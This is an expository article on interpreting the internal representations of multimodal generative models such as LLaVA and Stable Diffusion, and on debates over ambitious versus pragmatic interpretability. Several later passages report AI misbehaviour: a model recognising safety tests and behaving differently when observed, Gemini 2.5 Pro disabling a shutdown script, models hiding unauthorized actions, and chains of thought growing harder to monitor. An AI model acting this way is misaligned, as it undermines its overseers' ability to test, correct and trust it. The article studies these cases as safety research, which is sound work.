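# Explaining the internal representations of large multimodal generative models: what resists explanation and what current methods can read

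## How multimodal generative models represent text, images and sound

A multimodal generative model is a neural network that works with more than one kind of data, or modality (text, images, sound, video), and produces new data of at least one kind. Examples include chatbots that answer questions about photographs and programs that draw pictures from written descriptions. Some of the numbers inside a model, called weights, are set during training and stay the same from one use to the next. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model used in much of the research on explaining such models, has about seven billion weights. The model computes other numbers anew for each input, and people who ask how a model represents a picture mostly want to understand these.

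Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, sort multimodal models into three families. Contrastive models score how well an image and a text match. Generative vision-language models take in both and write text, while text-to-image diffusion models turn text into images. Lin, Basu and colleagues left out unified models, which both interpret and generate images, because they found no studies of these models' internal mechanisms. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) have begun to fill this gap by examining six unified models in *The Elephant in the Question*.

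The numbers that enter a multimodal generative model are easy to interpret. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) describes an image of height H and width W as H × W × 3 values, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A video of T frames has T × H × W × 3 values, and a sound recording is a table of S samples by C channels. Nobody can interpret the values past the network's first layers as directly.

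### From a photograph to a written answer

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5-7B a photograph of a dog on a sofa and asks what animal it shows. The question is easier to turn into numbers than the photograph. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has a row in a table of learned numbers. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token at the start of the computation. In this model the vector has 4,096 entries, according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026).

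A photograph has no vocabulary entries to look up, so converting it to vectors takes more steps. The software makes it square, resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, 576 in all, each 14 pixels on a side. The idea of treating a picture as a sequence of patches comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, could classify images well in this form. LLaVA passes the patches through a transformer called the vision encoder, which returns one vector per patch. Inside the encoder, information can pass between any two patches, so the vector for a corner of the sofa may also carry information about the dog.

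What the encoder extracts depends on its training. LLaVA uses the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP also has a text encoder, and its training is contrastive. A batch of N images and their N captions has N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). In the resulting shared space, an image lies closer to its own caption than to others, although images and texts as groups still occupy separate regions.

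This objective scores one summary vector per image, but LLaVA uses the 576 patch vectors, which contrastive training shaped only indirectly. An image encoder can also be useful to a language model without having been trained on captions, though the results are worse. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, attached different encoders to language models and had another model grade the resulting captions from 1 to 10. Captions from combinations with CLIP or its relative SigLIP averaged 6.8, while those from combinations with DINOv2, which was trained without any text, averaged 4.4.

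A small network called the connector then converts each patch vector to the width of the language model's embeddings. LLaVA-1.5 uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers, which are two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that this worked better than the single linear map of the first LLaVA. The connector outputs 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, called visual tokens. They have the same shape as word embeddings but match no entry in the vocabulary, and what they mean is a separate research question. Qwen2.5-VL, a later model, follows the same general plan. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes its patch vectors as "simply put in the context of the language model".

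The language model now receives one sequence, the visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question, and passes it through 32 layers. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the work of a layer as a sum:

hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + fᵢ(l)

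Here hᵢ(l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l. The term a is the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and f is the output of a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Because each layer adds to the previous state instead of replacing it, information that entered early can remain through the last layer.

Attention is the only route between positions, so it matters a good deal for explanation. From each hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all by multiplication with learned matrices, and then combines them:

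Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of each key vector, keeps the scores from getting too large. The mask M sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and the output at each position is the weighted average of the values. A layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads".

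In LLaVA the image precedes the question, and the causal mask prevents image positions from attending to later text. The hidden states at the 576 visual positions are therefore the same whatever the user asks, and any computation specific to the question must happen at the text positions that follow.

To produce the answer, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields a score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

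*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the common practice of leaving vision tokens out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the model never has to predict them. A hidden state over the dog's ear therefore only has to be useful at later text positions, and it doesn't have to resemble the word "ear" or any other word.

Other vision-language models use this design but differ in how much of the image each visual token covers. InternVL3.5 takes in 448 × 448 pixels and merges each 2 × 2 block of visual tokens into one, which leaves 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Gemma 3 starts from 896 × 896 pixels and averages 4,096 patch vectors down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each visual token in Gemma 3 therefore covers a square 56 pixels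 wide, compared with 14 in LLaVA-1.5, so a dog's ear may have its own token in one model but not in the other.

### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model takes text as input and generates an image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that reduced the computation enough for such models to be widely used. Stable Diffusion follows this design.

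A text encoder, often the text half of CLIP, turns a prompt such as "a lighthouse in fog" into a short sequence of vectors. Rombach and colleagues observe that most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people cannot perceive, so they first train an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image x into a smaller block of numbers z, the image code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from z. In an example from *oboro* (2025), a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a code of 64 × 64 × 4, using a downsampling factor of 8 and four channels. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use 16 channels, which preserves more of the fine detail, such as small lettering.

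The image code keeps the layout of the picture. Each position lines up with a square of pixels, and *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) notes that the channels look like shrunken versions of the original when displayed as pictures. The encoder computes each position from a larger area around its square, so neighboring positions depend on some of the same pixels.

The generator itself learns by removing noise. During training, the software encodes a real picture, mixes random noise ε into its code by an amount that depends on a time step t, and has the network estimate the noise from the result. The loss is the average squared error:

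L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here z_t is the noisy code, τ(y) is the encoded prompt, and ε_θ is the network's estimate. Many newer models use flow matching, a variant in which the network estimates the direction from the clean code to the noise.

When a user types a prompt, there is no picture to encode, so the process starts from a 64 × 64 × 4 block of pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the block, and a sampling procedure removes some of it. The result is the input to the next step. Rombach and colleagues cite 25 to 1,000 steps for earlier diffusion models, and developers have since trained versions that need only a few. After the last step, the decoder turns the finished code into pixels in a single pass.

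Two kinds of network do the denoising. The first Stable Diffusion models use a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that processes the code at several resolutions, from fine to coarse and back. The prompt enters through cross-attention, in which the image positions supply the queries and the prompt's vectors supply the keys and values, so each position has its own weighting of the prompt's tokens. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) places these cross-attention layers at several of the U-Net's resolutions. Information flows only from text to image, and the U-Net does not change the prompt vectors produced by the text encoder.

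Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image now use diffusion transformers, according to *TIDE* (2026). These models split the image code into tokens, join them with the text tokens in one sequence and apply attention to the whole sequence. The text representations therefore change along with the image representations at every layer and denoising step. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that the text representations come to hold information about the current state of the image. A search for where such a model represents "lighthouse" therefore has to cover both text and image positions. In Qwen-Image, text and image tokens pass through separate weights within each block and interact only in attention, according to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

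*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a diffusion transformer with 5 billion weights that takes its text vectors from a frozen language model with 9 billion. A 1024 × 1024 pixel image occupies 4,096 tokens, and the prompt can occupy as many. In the complete system, GPT-6 rewrites a short request as a detailed layout before the generator runs, so some of what appears in an image may originate outside the image model.

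### Video, sound and unified models

Video usually enters a vision-language model as a series of still frames. In one setup in *Script* (2025), the vision encoder produces 729 visual tokens for each of 64 sampled frames, and thinning reduces the total to 10,816, or 169 per frame on average. Analyzing the hidden states cannot recover what happened between the sampled frames.

Models can represent sound in several ways. One second of stereo at CD quality is 88,200 samples, too many to treat each as a token. A neural codec such as Meta's EnCodec compresses the waveform into a much shorter series of codes, which a generator can produce instead of raw samples. Another approach is to generate sound as an image. Riffusion is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on spectrograms (pictures of frequency against time). It generates a spectrogram from a prompt and separate software converts that to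 audio, so the model's internals are those of an image model.

Unified models combine understanding and image generation in one system, and Braun and colleagues describe three ways of building them. HunyuanImage-3.0 and Show-o2 process text and image tokens in one shared transformer. BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 use a second set of weights for image generation, which receives the text's keys and values in each layer. Liquid and Janus-Pro generate an image one token at a time, much as a language model generates text. This last method requires the image to be made discrete, as *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) explains. An encoder replaces each part of the image with an entry from a learned list, called the codebook, and the model predicts each entry from those before it.

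A model's representations depend on how much it shares between reading images and generating them. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained matched models, starting from a language model with 1.7 billion weights. When all tokens shared the same weights, learning to generate images improved the understanding of images, but the generated images got worse, and their score on a measure of human preference fell from 7.05 to 5.92. When all image tokens had a separate branch, the generated images improved but understanding weakened. The team avoided both losses by using the language weights for images that the model reads and a separate branch only for the noisy tokens of an image being generated.

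*SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) divides the work in the same way and also omits the vision encoder and the image code. Two small convolutional layers turn each square of 32 × 32 pixels into a token, and a light decoder turns tokens back into pixels. Tokens of the image being generated can attend to the text and images before them, but a mask stops those earlier tokens from attending to the new image.

### Two meanings of "latent", and how many numbers there are

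The word "latent" has two meanings in the literature. Rombach and colleagues use it for the image code, a single block of numbers that the denoising network receives and updates, and that a decoder turns into a picture. Krojer and colleagues use "latent representations" for hidden states, which exist at every position and every layer of any transformer and have no such decoder. A diffusion model has both, since its network receives the image code at each step and computes many hidden states while estimating the noise. "Decoding the latents" of an image generator may therefore mean converting the image code into a picture, which is an ordinary part of generation, or interpreting the hidden states, which would be a research result.

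The table below gives the sizes for the two examples, with 50 denoising steps as an assumption.

| What one could record | Calculation | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph given to LLaVA-1.5-7B | 336 × 336 × 3 | 338,688 |
| Its visual tokens | 576 × 4,096 | 2,359,296 |
| Hidden states at the visual positions, all layers | 576 × 4,096 × 32 | 75,497,472 |
| Picture from Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 × 3 | 786,432 |
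| Its image code | 64 × 64 × 4 | 16,384 |
| The image code at each of 50 steps | 16,384 × 50 | 819,200 |

The vision-language model represents a photograph with many more numbers than the photograph contains. It turns each patch of 588 pixel values into a visual token of 4,096 numbers. Over 32 layers, the tokens for the whole photograph add up to about 75 million numbers, more than 200 for each original pixel value. This count excludes the vision encoder, the text positions and the intermediate results inside each layer. The 10,816 tokens of the video example would produce about 1.4 billion numbers in a model of the same width and depth.

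The image code is 48 times smaller than the picture, but it changes at every denoising step, and the model computes far more hidden-state values for each change than the code contains. SenseNova-U1.5, which has 42 layers and a width of 4,096, represents a picture of 2048 × 2048 pixels as 4,096 tokens, so it produces roughly 700 million hidden-state values per step.

Anyone who has the weights and can run the model can record all of this exactly. At two bytes per number, the 75 million values for the photograph take up about 151 megabytes. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million captions through a language model and stored the hidden states of every token at eight layers. This took about two hours of GPU computation and 26 gigabytes of storage in a compact number format. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* lists saving the activations as only the first step of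 a standard experiment, but still describes these models' internal mechanisms as "largely opaque".

Researchers can measure a model's internal values exactly, which they often cannot do with brains, but it is hard to work out what those values mean. Suppose that at layer 16, the 2,000th number in the hidden state for the part of the image showing the dog's ear is 0.7. A second run will give the same value, up to rounding. But no engineer assigned a meaning to that number, and training shaped it only insofar as it helped the model produce the right text. It may reflect fur, an edge or, in combination with neighbouring numbers, a dozen things at once. It may also have no bearing on the answer "dog".

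## What a full explanation would require and what researchers now aim for

Before asking what a hidden state means, one has to settle what would count as an explanation. Suppose a vision-language model like LLaVA receives a photograph of the Eiffel Tower with the question "Which landmark is this?" and answers correctly. A researcher could make four claims about the model, each stronger than the one before:

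1. Some hidden state contains the information that the photograph shows the Eiffel Tower.
2. The model uses that information when it answers.
3. The researcher knows the steps by which the model gets from the photograph to the name.
4. The researcher can give such an account for everything the model does.

### What each claim would need

To support the claim that the information is present, a researcher can collect hidden states from many photographs, some of them showing the tower, and train a probe (a small classifier) to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new photographs, the hidden states carry information that correlates with the tower's presence, though not necessarily information about the tower itself. If most of the tower photographs also show Paris streets, for example, the probe may have learned to detect streets. Even a probe that does detect the tower gives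 no evidence that later layers use the information.

To show that a model uses the information it carries, a researcher has to interfere with the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt two tests from the work of Jacqueline Harding. One is to remove information about the Eiffel Tower from the hidden states and see whether the model gets worse at naming it. The other is to copy the relevant hidden state into the model while it processes a photograph of Big Ben, which should make it more likely to answer "Eiffel Tower". Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the word "representation" for patterns that carry the information and pass both tests, so by their standard a successful probe alone does not establish that a model represents anything.

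An account of the steps must also identify the image positions where the outline and the ironwork become something specific to the Eiffel Tower, the attention heads that carry this to the text positions, and where the model turns it into a name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attempted accounts of this kind for a range of behaviours in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method they call circuit tracing. A claim to explain all of a model's behaviour would require such an account for everything else the model can do with a picture, such as reading a menu or counting people, including on inputs nobody has thought to test.

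Two measures help in judging such explanations. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Coverage is how much of the model's activity or behaviour it explains.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the same outputs as the model. Suppose one researcher thinks the model recognizes the shape of the tower, and another thinks it reads the word "Paris" on signs in the background. If every test photograph contains both cues, the two accounts predict the same answers and are equally faithful in this sense. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter because an explanation E must also predict intermediate activations sᵢ at each layer i. It is faithful to the extent that these match the model's activations xᵢ on inputs from a data distribution D. At most one of the two accounts can do well on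 this measure.

An explanation's faithfulness depends on the distribution D, which is easy to overlook. An explanation tested only on postcard views may be faithful there and fail on a night photograph taken from below. Faithfulness and coverage are also separate properties. An exact description of what one attention head does on one photograph is faithful but covers almost nothing, while "the model matches pictures to names it learned from captions" covers nearly every landmark question but identifies no internal step.

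Explaining the model also doesn't explain the whole product. If an app searches the web for similar pictures before the model answers, the name in the answer may come from the search results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count this as a limit of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal causes, because the field has settled on explaining models rather than the systems built around them.

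### Why an explanation has to be short

People who want a model explained want to know what algorithm it uses and what the algorithm is for. A description can be perfectly faithful and complete without telling them either. LLaVA's seven billion weights and the code to run them reproduce every hidden state and answer the model will ever give, but in the neuroscientist David Marr's terms, they describe only the implementation.

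The weights lack the compression that an explanation needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the example of an ideal pendulum, whose position at every moment follows from one equation and the starting conditions. Someone who has these can discard a table of its measured positions. Random noise has no such regularity, so there is nothing in it to understand. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to follow. A person must also be able to use the shorter version to predict or reproduce what the model does.

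How short an explanation can be depends on its purpose. A developer who wants the model to stop guessing at buildings it cannot identify may need only a rough account of where its confidence comes from. Someone who has to guarantee that it will never misidentify a building needs far more detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that how to measure precision also depends on the purpose. They conclude that no general procedure can find the best explanation for every model and every use.

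Some of what a model does may be hard to explain briefly. A model that can name ten thousand buildings has to store something about each of them, and any summary a person can hold in mind will leave most of that out. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) suspect that networks in general have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They think the field's successes so far come from the legible part. If they are right, an explanation short enough to understand will usually be incomplete.

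### Concepts that people may not have

A short explanation of a model could still be impossible to understand if it relied on concepts that nobody has. For example, the model might sort photographs by a mixture of texture, camera angle and haze that helps it identify landmarks but has no name in any language.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this with two sets, the concepts the machine uses (C_M) and the concepts people understand (C_H). The difficult concepts are those in C_M but not in C_H. People could learn some of them, given effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, which affect the model's computation but which no one can translate into human terms. If a model has many alien concepts and depends on them, interpretability cannot succeed on that model.

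The Principle of Explanatory Optimism expresses the hope that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. A weaker form says only that they can understand most of it. The idea is modelled on computational universality, which means that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand one another.

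Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and offer no argument that it is true, though they do argue that the field depends on at least the weak form. The principle isn't yet precise enough to test, because they leave open which intelligences it applies to and how to measure "most". The readable results so far support it less than they may seem to, because the methods favour readable results. For example, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs hidden states from a few active features in a large dictionary, and researchers chose this form partly because they expected the features to be easier for people to understand. The autoencoder could miss a concept that the model stores in some other way.

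*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) accepts that humans and machines have different concepts and proposes making new words for them. Some of these words would teach a machine a precise human concept, and others would let people refer to a concept the machine already has. A good new word has to be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. In the landmark example, "tower-like" would be too vague and a list of 4,096 activation values would be too detailed.

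As a proof of concept, Hewitt and colleagues made one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes them more varied. Both worked, which shows that a new word can help people control a model. But people already understand length and variety, so the demonstrations didn't test the harder task of teaching people a concept that only the model had.

### Two laboratories change their aims

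For several years the best-known research groups aimed at something close to the claim about all behaviour. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described Anthropic's work as laying a foundation. The immediate task was to deal with superposition, in which networks are thought to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Scaling the methods to whole models would come later. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that one reason people wanted this was to be able to say for sure that a model contained no deception.

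Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, Nanda thought that the most ambitious vision was probably dead. On December 1, 2025 his team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with the progress that they and others had made, including their own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, and they listed several obstacles besides superposition:

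- Methods that split hidden states into features leave a substantial error, which shows no sign of going away.
- Networks repair themselves. When a researcher removes one component, others can compensate, so the answer "Eiffel Tower" may survive the removal of something the model normally relies on.
- Models increasingly work through long chains of sampled text and calls to other software, and a single pass through the network is only a small part of that.

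The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and looks for a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress on that problem. It tries simple methods before complicated ones. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests but had become good at recognizing them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's hidden states on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

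Of the four claims, this supports the one about use but provides very little evidence about the steps. Nanda and colleagues point out that even the evidence of use has a gap, because the subtracted direction might also contain something related to misalignment. In that case, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover, though they don't believe this happened.

Sometimes the team investigates a model's behavior without looking inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the researchers read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they clarified the priority in the prompt, the model always complied.

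A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3. The team had aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

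The main reason Nanda and colleagues gave was that the ambitious work had achieved little, while Lindsey's is that safety teams need results urgently. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know why. Reading the chain of thought, which worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro, may also be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For monitoring, it may be enough to know that a hidden state contains a sign of trouble, but finding the cause of an incident requires at least evidence that the model used that information, and often some of the steps in its computation.

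### The case for still trying to understand everything

Four days after the Google DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving a personal view, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a little information with each print but can build up a wrong picture. A real debugger shows many mistaken assumptions at once. The difference matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as with the steering of Sonnet 4.5. Gao also expects future AI to differ a lot from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

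Other critics worry about how the shift affects research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and thought that planning for impact steers people away from such discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) makes a narrower objection. If researchers judge interpretability methods by the same task scores as methods that never look inside the model, the methods that score well will survive, whether or not they produce understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by pointing out that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to find a hidden goal that someone else has trained into a model. Asked whether they are giving up, they say that they are "in a strictly technical sense", but they still want some people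 to continue with full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

Gao thinks the ambitious work is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Their circuit (the set of connected parts that does the task) had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all, and it left out the feed-forward networks. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained new models designed to have simple circuits rather than explaining existing ones. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also favours building understandable systems, and expresses confidence that this can work for the most advanced models.

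A commenter replying to Gao questioned whether the goal is possible even in principle, arguing that AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and that no person can hold all of it in mind. Looking up the relevant part when a question arises doesn't fully solve this, because to be certain that the tower's shape produced the answer, one would have to rule out every other route through the network, including one that becomes active only when a photograph has a particular watermark. A defender of the goal could settle for strong but incomplete evidence. The commenter had once been more optimistic about that but now thought it hard in practice, partly because networks repair themselves, and saw little reason to call such a reduced goal ambitious.

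Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible and reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised. Gao proposes an interpretable GPT-1 as a milestone. GPT-1 is a 2018 model that cannot take images and has about 117 million weights, a sixtieth as many as LLaVA.

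## Why these representations are harder to read than earlier black-box models

Size explains only part of the difficulty. People called machine-learning models black boxes long before any had billions of weights, and the tools they built to explain those models were often useful. The older models had starting points for an explanation, such as named inputs, a single score to explain, or one fairly small vector that determined a whole picture. Multimodal generative models have far fewer of these starting points.

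### What people could read in four earlier kinds of model

A bank might use a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, to assess loan applications. Each application is a row in a table, with columns for income, age, existing debt and so on. Each tree applies a series of tests like "income below 30,000", and the ensemble combines the results of several hundred trees. The ensemble counts as a black box because nobody can follow all the trees at once. But every test refers to a named column, so standard tools can divide an applicant's score among the columns. An applicant can understand "your existing debt lowered the score", even if experts disagree about the fairest way to divide it.

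Unlike a column in a table, a pixel position has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 100 and column 200 may show a dog in one photograph and the sky in the next. The model has to compute concepts such as "dog" or "sofa" from the pixels, and an investigator then has to find them among the hidden states.

Image classifiers were also black boxes, but their outputs were simple. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, typically gives one score to each of 1,000 fixed labels. An investigator can pick the score for "Labrador retriever", compute how much each region of the photograph affects it and draw the result as a heatmap. When the output is a paragraph or a picture, it is less obvious what to explain. If LLaVA generates an answer of 50 tokens, it makes 50 choices from a vocabulary of 32,000, and explaining why the first token is "The" does little to explain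 why the answer mentions a dog. A generated picture can have 786,432 pixel values. An investigator could run a classifier on the picture and explain its score for "lighthouse", but the explanation would then include the classifier's own mistakes.

Having two kinds of input makes a model harder to explain. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that takes a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. The model ignores the X-ray and relies on the phrase "common cold". But a heatmap highlights parts of the lungs, and a separate method highlights words in the notes. Both look sensible, and together they suggest that the model combined the two sources. Methods designed for a single kind of input miss the problem because they don't test how much each input matters given the other. Agarwal also points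 out that the parts of a multimodal model often lack common units. In LLaVA, for instance, neuron 500 in a layer of the vision encoder doesn't correspond to neuron 500 in a layer of the language model.

Word vectors, which became popular around 2013, had no labelled dimensions either, but each word had only one vector, usually of a few hundred numbers. Their directions turned out to be meaningful. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites this example and points to criticism of it. The vector for "bank" was the same in every sentence, so its nearest neighbours had to be listed only once. Even words with several meanings were manageable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 proof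 that, under a certain model of how text is produced, the vector of such a word is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per meaning.

LLaVA still starts from a table that gives each text token a fixed vector, but it computes its visual tokens from the image. After the first layers, the hidden state for "bank" depends on the preceding words and the image, and it differs from layer to layer.

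The fourth case is closest to today's image generators. An early generator, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a variational autoencoder (VAE), turns a random vector of perhaps 100 or 512 numbers into a picture in one pass. Almost all the differences between two pictures come from that vector, so researchers could change it slightly and see how the picture changed. They found directions that added a smile or turned a face to the side. Adding and subtracting vectors, as with the word vectors for "king" and "queen", often worked too.

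Stable Diffusion has no equivalent vector. Its starting noise has 16,384 numbers in the earlier example, the network receives the prompt separately at each of perhaps 50 steps, and what the hidden states represent can change from step to step. A researcher can still change the starting noise slightly, but the effect on the lighthouse depends on everything the network does afterwards.

### Axes without labels

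The people who built VAEs often wanted not only meaningful directions but also a "disentangled" representation, in which each number in the vector controls one thing. For example, the first number might control the size of an object and the second the brightness of the scene. We should not expect VAEs to learn such a representation by default.

Suppose a tiny network describes each picture with two numbers, (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a sofa. The next layer detects dogs by multiplying these numbers by the weights (1, 0) and adding the results, which gives 1 for the dog and 0 for the sofa. If we rotate both the descriptions and the weights by 45 degrees, the dog becomes (0.71, 0.71), the sofa becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and the weights become (0.71, 0.71). The detector still gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the dog and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for the sofa, so the network behaves identically, but both numbers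 are now nonzero for both objects.

The same works with any number of dimensions. If h is the hidden state, W the weights of the next layer and M any linear transformation that one can undo, then

(W M⁻¹)(M h) = W h

Elhage and colleagues say that such a representation has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the network's design makes the axes more special than other directions. Their examples include word embeddings and the transformer's residual stream, which is the running sum of hidden states to which each layer adds. One could rotate the residual stream in LLaVA by rotating everything that goes into the sum, including the visual tokens, and undoing the rotation wherever a layer takes the sum as input. The normalization steps allow this because, once their learned scaling factors have been moved into the neighbouring weights, they depend only on a vector's length, which rotation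 doesn't change. The rotated LLaVA would give the same answers, but the 2,000th number over the dog's ear would be different, so that number may not mean anything in particular.

The feed-forward networks inside each layer are different because they apply a nonlinear function to each number separately. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. It would turn the rotated sofa (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), and rotating this back gives (0.5, 0.5), which represents dog and sofa equally. The choice of axes therefore affects the computation, which can make features more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for such an axis, and most of the dispute described below is about these neurons.

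A theorem extends the point about rotation to learning from data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider data generated from two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d, whose joint density is the product of the separate densities:

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) ⋯ p(z_d)

There are provably infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though each entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere, for every i and j).

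Suppose, for example, that size and brightness are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two mixtures of size and brightness that are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that starts from the mixtures and first undoes the rotation will produce the same pictures, equally often, as one that starts from size and brightness. A learner that gets only the pictures can't determine which generator made them, even with unlimited data. Any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to the starting variables of at least one generator.

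The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. A learner may have labels for some of the factors, or its design may favour the natural solution over the mixed ones. Real data may also have structure that the theorem ignores, as the team wrote in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). The proof covers only independent factors, although in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) they expect something similar to hold for dependent ones.

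Someone explaining a trained model has more to work with than the learner in the theorem. They have the weights, can change hidden states to see what happens, and can label examples. Captions also name many of the things in a picture. So the theorem doesn't rule out finding a direction for "dog". But it is a reason to be careful when a method takes unlabelled hidden states and returns a tidy set of axes, because many other sets may fit the data equally well, and the method may have returned this one only because of its own assumptions.

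### More features than dimensions

If LLaVA stores features in superposition, it has more features than the 4,096 dimensions of each hidden state, so no rotation could give every feature its own axis. If the features were only rotated relative to the axes, finding the right rotation would be enough to read one concept from each of the 4,096 numbers.

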